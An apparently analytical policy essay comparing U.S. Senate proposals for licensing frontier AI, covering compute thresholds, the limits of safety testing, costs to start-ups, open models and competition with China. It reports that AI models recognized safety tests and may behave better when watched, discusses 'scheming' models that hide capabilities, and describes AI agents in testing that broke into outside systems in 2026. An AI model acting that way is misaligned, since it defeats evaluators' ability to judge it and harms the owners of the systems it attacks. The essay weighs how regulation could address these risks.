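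*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is convincing if the threshold determines which models are dangerous, but less so if it only determines who has to notify the government and run tests. Romney, Reed, Moran and King used it mostly in the second way, since a model above the threshold could still get a license. Their approach misses small, dangerous models, and to cover those Congress would need the kind of capability rule that the senators behind the roadmap wanted.

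### Whether tests can support a license

The April framework would have required "sufficient safeguards" against four kinds of weapons risk before a model could be licensed. Officials would therefore have needed a way to measure safeguards, which is harder than measuring compute.

Testing before release is difficult partly because rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail once in every 1,000 attempts to get help with a pathogen. Testers who make 300 attempts have about a 74% chance of seeing no failure. After release, people who make 1,000 attempts between them have about a 63% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Software can automate the attempts, but an expert may have to judge whether the answers would help anyone. The calculation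 also treats the attempts as independent, but a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.

The result also depends on how much computing power the testers use. As with the example of 20 attempts above, a model may fail to produce a dangerous answer on the first try and succeed on a later one. Better prompts and tools keep appearing after release, so a test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. The roadmap acknowledged that testing methods would change over time. The April framework, as published, called for licensing a model once and had no provision for retesting.

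A more troubling problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models had written during safety tests that they thought they were being tested. Anthropic also found that suppressing a model's internal signs of recognizing a test made it behave somewhat worse in some cases. A good result may therefore partly reflect the model's recognition of the test. This matters most for judging whether a model will deceive its operators or evade control, risks that the April license would not have covered. It could also affect tests of safeguards, if a model refuses more reliably when it suspects it is being tested.

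S. 2938 is the only one of the four documents that tries to deal with systems that hide their true capabilities. Hawley and Blumenthal count this behavior as "scheming" and ask for "blind model evaluations" where feasible, but they don't define the latter term. It could mean that the testers don't know whose model they have, or that the model gets no sign that it is being tested. Only the second would help with this problem. They also ask for attacks by experts as skilled as sophisticated criminals or foreign agents, which is a more demanding test than a fixed list of questions.

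S. 5616 relies more on standardization. Standard tests treat companies equally and make results comparable. But a developer that runs the test itself and knows what is in it can train its model to do well. The bill partly addresses this problem because the evaluation can also assess the model's parameters and types of training data, which might show that the developer had prepared the model for the test.

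Opponents of licensing can fairly argue that an agency shouldn't hold up a product based on tests like these. Supporters respond that if nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the company should carry the burden of proof, as Bengio and Russell told the Senate in 2023. The two sides disagree mainly about whether delaying a safe model or releasing a dangerous one would do more harm.

Suppose a delay would cost a developer and its customers $200 million and would prevent an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. The delay is worth it on average if the chance of the attack is above 0.2%. Current tests can't distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, so officials would have to rely on judgment. Assuming more damage favors a license, while assuming a costlier delay favors notice and review. Neither group of senators published such estimates.

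Tests like these can find clear failures, such as a model that walks a novice through most of the steps toward a weapon, but they can't certify that a model is safe. A license could work if it meant only that competent testers had tried hard and found no clear failure. The April senators' phrase "sufficient safeguards" would have allowed that reading, but also a much stricter one, under which a cautious official might never have approved anything.

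### Start-ups and open models

Martin Casado and Andrew Ng had warned the Senate that licensing would protect large companies from smaller ones. The strength of this objection depends on how much it costs to build a model that requires a license.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $98 million, close to the $100 million training cost that California's vetoed SB 1047 used as a threshold. None of the four Senate documents includes an estimate of compliance costs. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million, that would be about 1% of the cost of training Grok 4 and 5% of the cost of the 10^26-operation run.

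A company that can raise $98 million for one training run can probably raise another $5 million for licensing, so the April license would not have burdened an ordinary start-up. It would have been a greater threat to companies just behind the leaders, which can afford one large run but have no staff who know how to satisfy a federal agency. The number of such companies would also grow each year. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $34 million after three years, and the same $5 million would add 15% to that.

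Delay may cost developers more than paperwork. Epoch AI found that frontier capabilities tend to reach open models, which people can run on their own computers, in less than a year. If a company has at most twelve months before a comparable model is free, a 90-day wait uses up at least a quarter of the time it has to charge for its lead. A company with several products can rely on revenue from the others while it waits, but a new entrant with a single model can't. The critics were right that the April framework set no deadline. S. 5616's time limit was an improvement for small developers, whatever its effect on the government's leverage.

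On competition, the Schumer roadmap instead encouraged committees to address the "unique challenges" facing start-ups. It also supported a government study of federal laws that affect companies' ability to compete in AI, and public computing power for researchers. These measures would help firms far from the frontier but do little for a company that needs several hundred million dollars of chips.

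The April framework would have allowed low-risk open models, but in practice its license would probably have pushed the largest models toward closed release, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards.

Whether this is bad depends partly on how valuable openness is. Researchers outside the big companies need a model's parameters for many kinds of safety work, and businesses use open models to avoid depending on one supplier. But once an open model is released, anything dangerous in it can't be recalled. The tiers in the April framework were an attempt to keep some of the benefits of openness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that most capability rules set out what a developer must do but barely address who may use the result. It proposes levels of access matched to a model's abilities, much like the April framework's tiers.

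Epoch's finding about open models also counts against the tiers. If an equally capable open model arrives within a year, perhaps from a foreign developer or from one just below the threshold, then restricting a model to vetted customers provides only a few months of protection. That can still be useful, because software companies could fix flaws that the model had helped to find, before criminals had the same help. The delay would help less against a biological threat, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take longer. So a license for one model makes most sense as a way to gain time, and only if someone uses that time to strengthen defenses.

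### Release as the checkpoint

The AI models that reached outside systems in the summer of 2026, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, did so while their developers were still testing them, so a license to release a model would not have applied.

It is possible to work out roughly which duties would have applied, though nobody outside the companies knows whether the models were above 10^26 operations. If they weren't, none of the three compute-based proposals would have covered them at all. If they were:

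- Under the April framework, the developer would have had to notify the oversight entity before training, build in safeguards against cyber threats and meet cybersecurity standards. Those standards were meant to stop outsiders from stealing or leaking a model, and the framework does not mention a model that breaks out by itself.
- S. 5616 would have required the developer to follow government standards for reducing cyber risks during development. A developer that ignored them could have faced daily fines. The office's power to block would not have helped, because it covers only deployment.
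- Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could have demanded the model's code, parameters and training details while the developer still had it in-house. The bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" would very likely have covered what happened.
- The roadmap's authors would have encouraged the company to test its systems in detail, which is what it was doing.

Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 fits these incidents best. It defines an adverse incident at length but, oddly, does not require anyone to report one. Officials would collect data on how likely such incidents are and develop "recommended containment protocols", but they would have no power to make a company adopt them or to stop a test that was going wrong.

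Both bills define deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer". If a model breaks into another company's computers, it has left its test environment, but its developer hasn't released it, sold it or provided access to it. A prosecutor could argue that careless containment amounts to providing access, but that would stretch the wording a long way, so a law meant to cover escapes should mention them.

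The same definition could hinder testing. It arguably covers lending a model to an outside laboratory, so a developer might have to meet the government's requirements before an independent evaluation could begin. A one- or two-sentence exception for testing in a secure facility would fix this, but neither bill has one.

MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argues that controls should begin before release because a model can do damage without a malicious user, and the incidents support this point. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* goes further and suggests that only developers who submit to oversight should be authorized to train potentially risky frontier systems, whereas the April framework called only for notice before training. A government could enforce such a restriction by making access to the newest chips conditional on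 taking part.

Requiring permission to train a model would have serious drawbacks. Officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, so they could assess the company's security and plans but not the model's abilities. The requirement would also involve the government in a firm's research at the stage when the firm most wants secrecy. Most of the risks in the senators' letter begin at release, because a terrorist can't use a model that stays in the laboratory unless he steals it.

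The incidents also complicate the case for mandatory testing. To test whether a model can attack computer networks, testers have to give it tools and something to attack. A law that requires more of these tests, on more capable models, will create more chances for a model to escape unless it also sets containment standards. The April framework would have required an evaluation without specifying where or how to run it. S. 2938's classified testing might take place in better-isolated facilities, although the senators did not specify any. Requiring secure test environments and reports of any escape would have addressed the 2026 incidents more directly than a license, and could have been combined with one.

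### Strategic importance

Both groups of senators thought AI mattered greatly to national power and worried about China, but they drew different conclusions.

In the U.S. Senate (2024) letter of April 16, Romney and his colleagues warned that advanced models "could one day be leveraged by terrorists or adversarial nation state regimes". They thought the government should oversee the few companies able to build such powerful technology. They also thought this oversight was compatible with American leadership, writing that the domestic industry must be able to "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries", a point they repeated almost word for word in S. 5616. That bill has American dominance in its title, but its main provisions would create an office that could stop an American company from releasing a model. The Office of Senator Maggie Hassan described the bill's purpose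 as "safeguarding U.S. national security against extreme risks".

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group hoped its roadmap would "ensure the United States remains at the forefront of innovation". The group mostly used competition with China as a reason to help the industry. It wanted committees to address AI's growing demand for electricity so that the country could "remain competitive with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, and to keep working on rules for self-driving vehicles because China was advancing quickly. It requested funding for the same reason. When it did consider strict controls, on exports and classified systems, it aimed to keep powerful AI away from adversaries.

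This second view kept its bipartisan support. In a 2025 Senate resolution, *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States’ advantage*, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, called AI "one of the defining technologies of the 21st century." They wanted the country to achieve and maintain dominance in it, a goal that a senator could vote for while also voting for licensing.

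The two views conflict only when a particular model is awaiting release. Imagine that an American company has finished a model with doubtful safeguards, and officials expect a Chinese rival to release an equally capable one next month. The April framework's evaluation "would only consider" whether the safeguards were sufficient. Read literally, this means an official could not count the country's need to release first as a reason to grant the license. Under S. 5616, the under secretary "may" prohibit a dangerous model but doesn't have to, and could allow its release for that reason. The roadmap would have left the choice to the company, which has its own reasons to release quickly.

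The change from "would only consider" to "may" has received much less attention than the loss of the license, but it matters because it too lets political and commercial pressure influence a decision that the April framework had confined to safety. Some of that flexibility is sensible, since a delay can do real strategic harm. But an official under pressure to keep up with China will often conclude that a release can't wait, and the bill does not require the office to explain a decision to allow one.

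Hawley and Blumenthal took the argument for supervision furthest. Their testing program would have to develop options for government oversight of artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Their bill would only have the Energy Department study nationalization, but if a technology is so important that the government might one day take it over, it is hard to argue that officials shouldn't examine it first.
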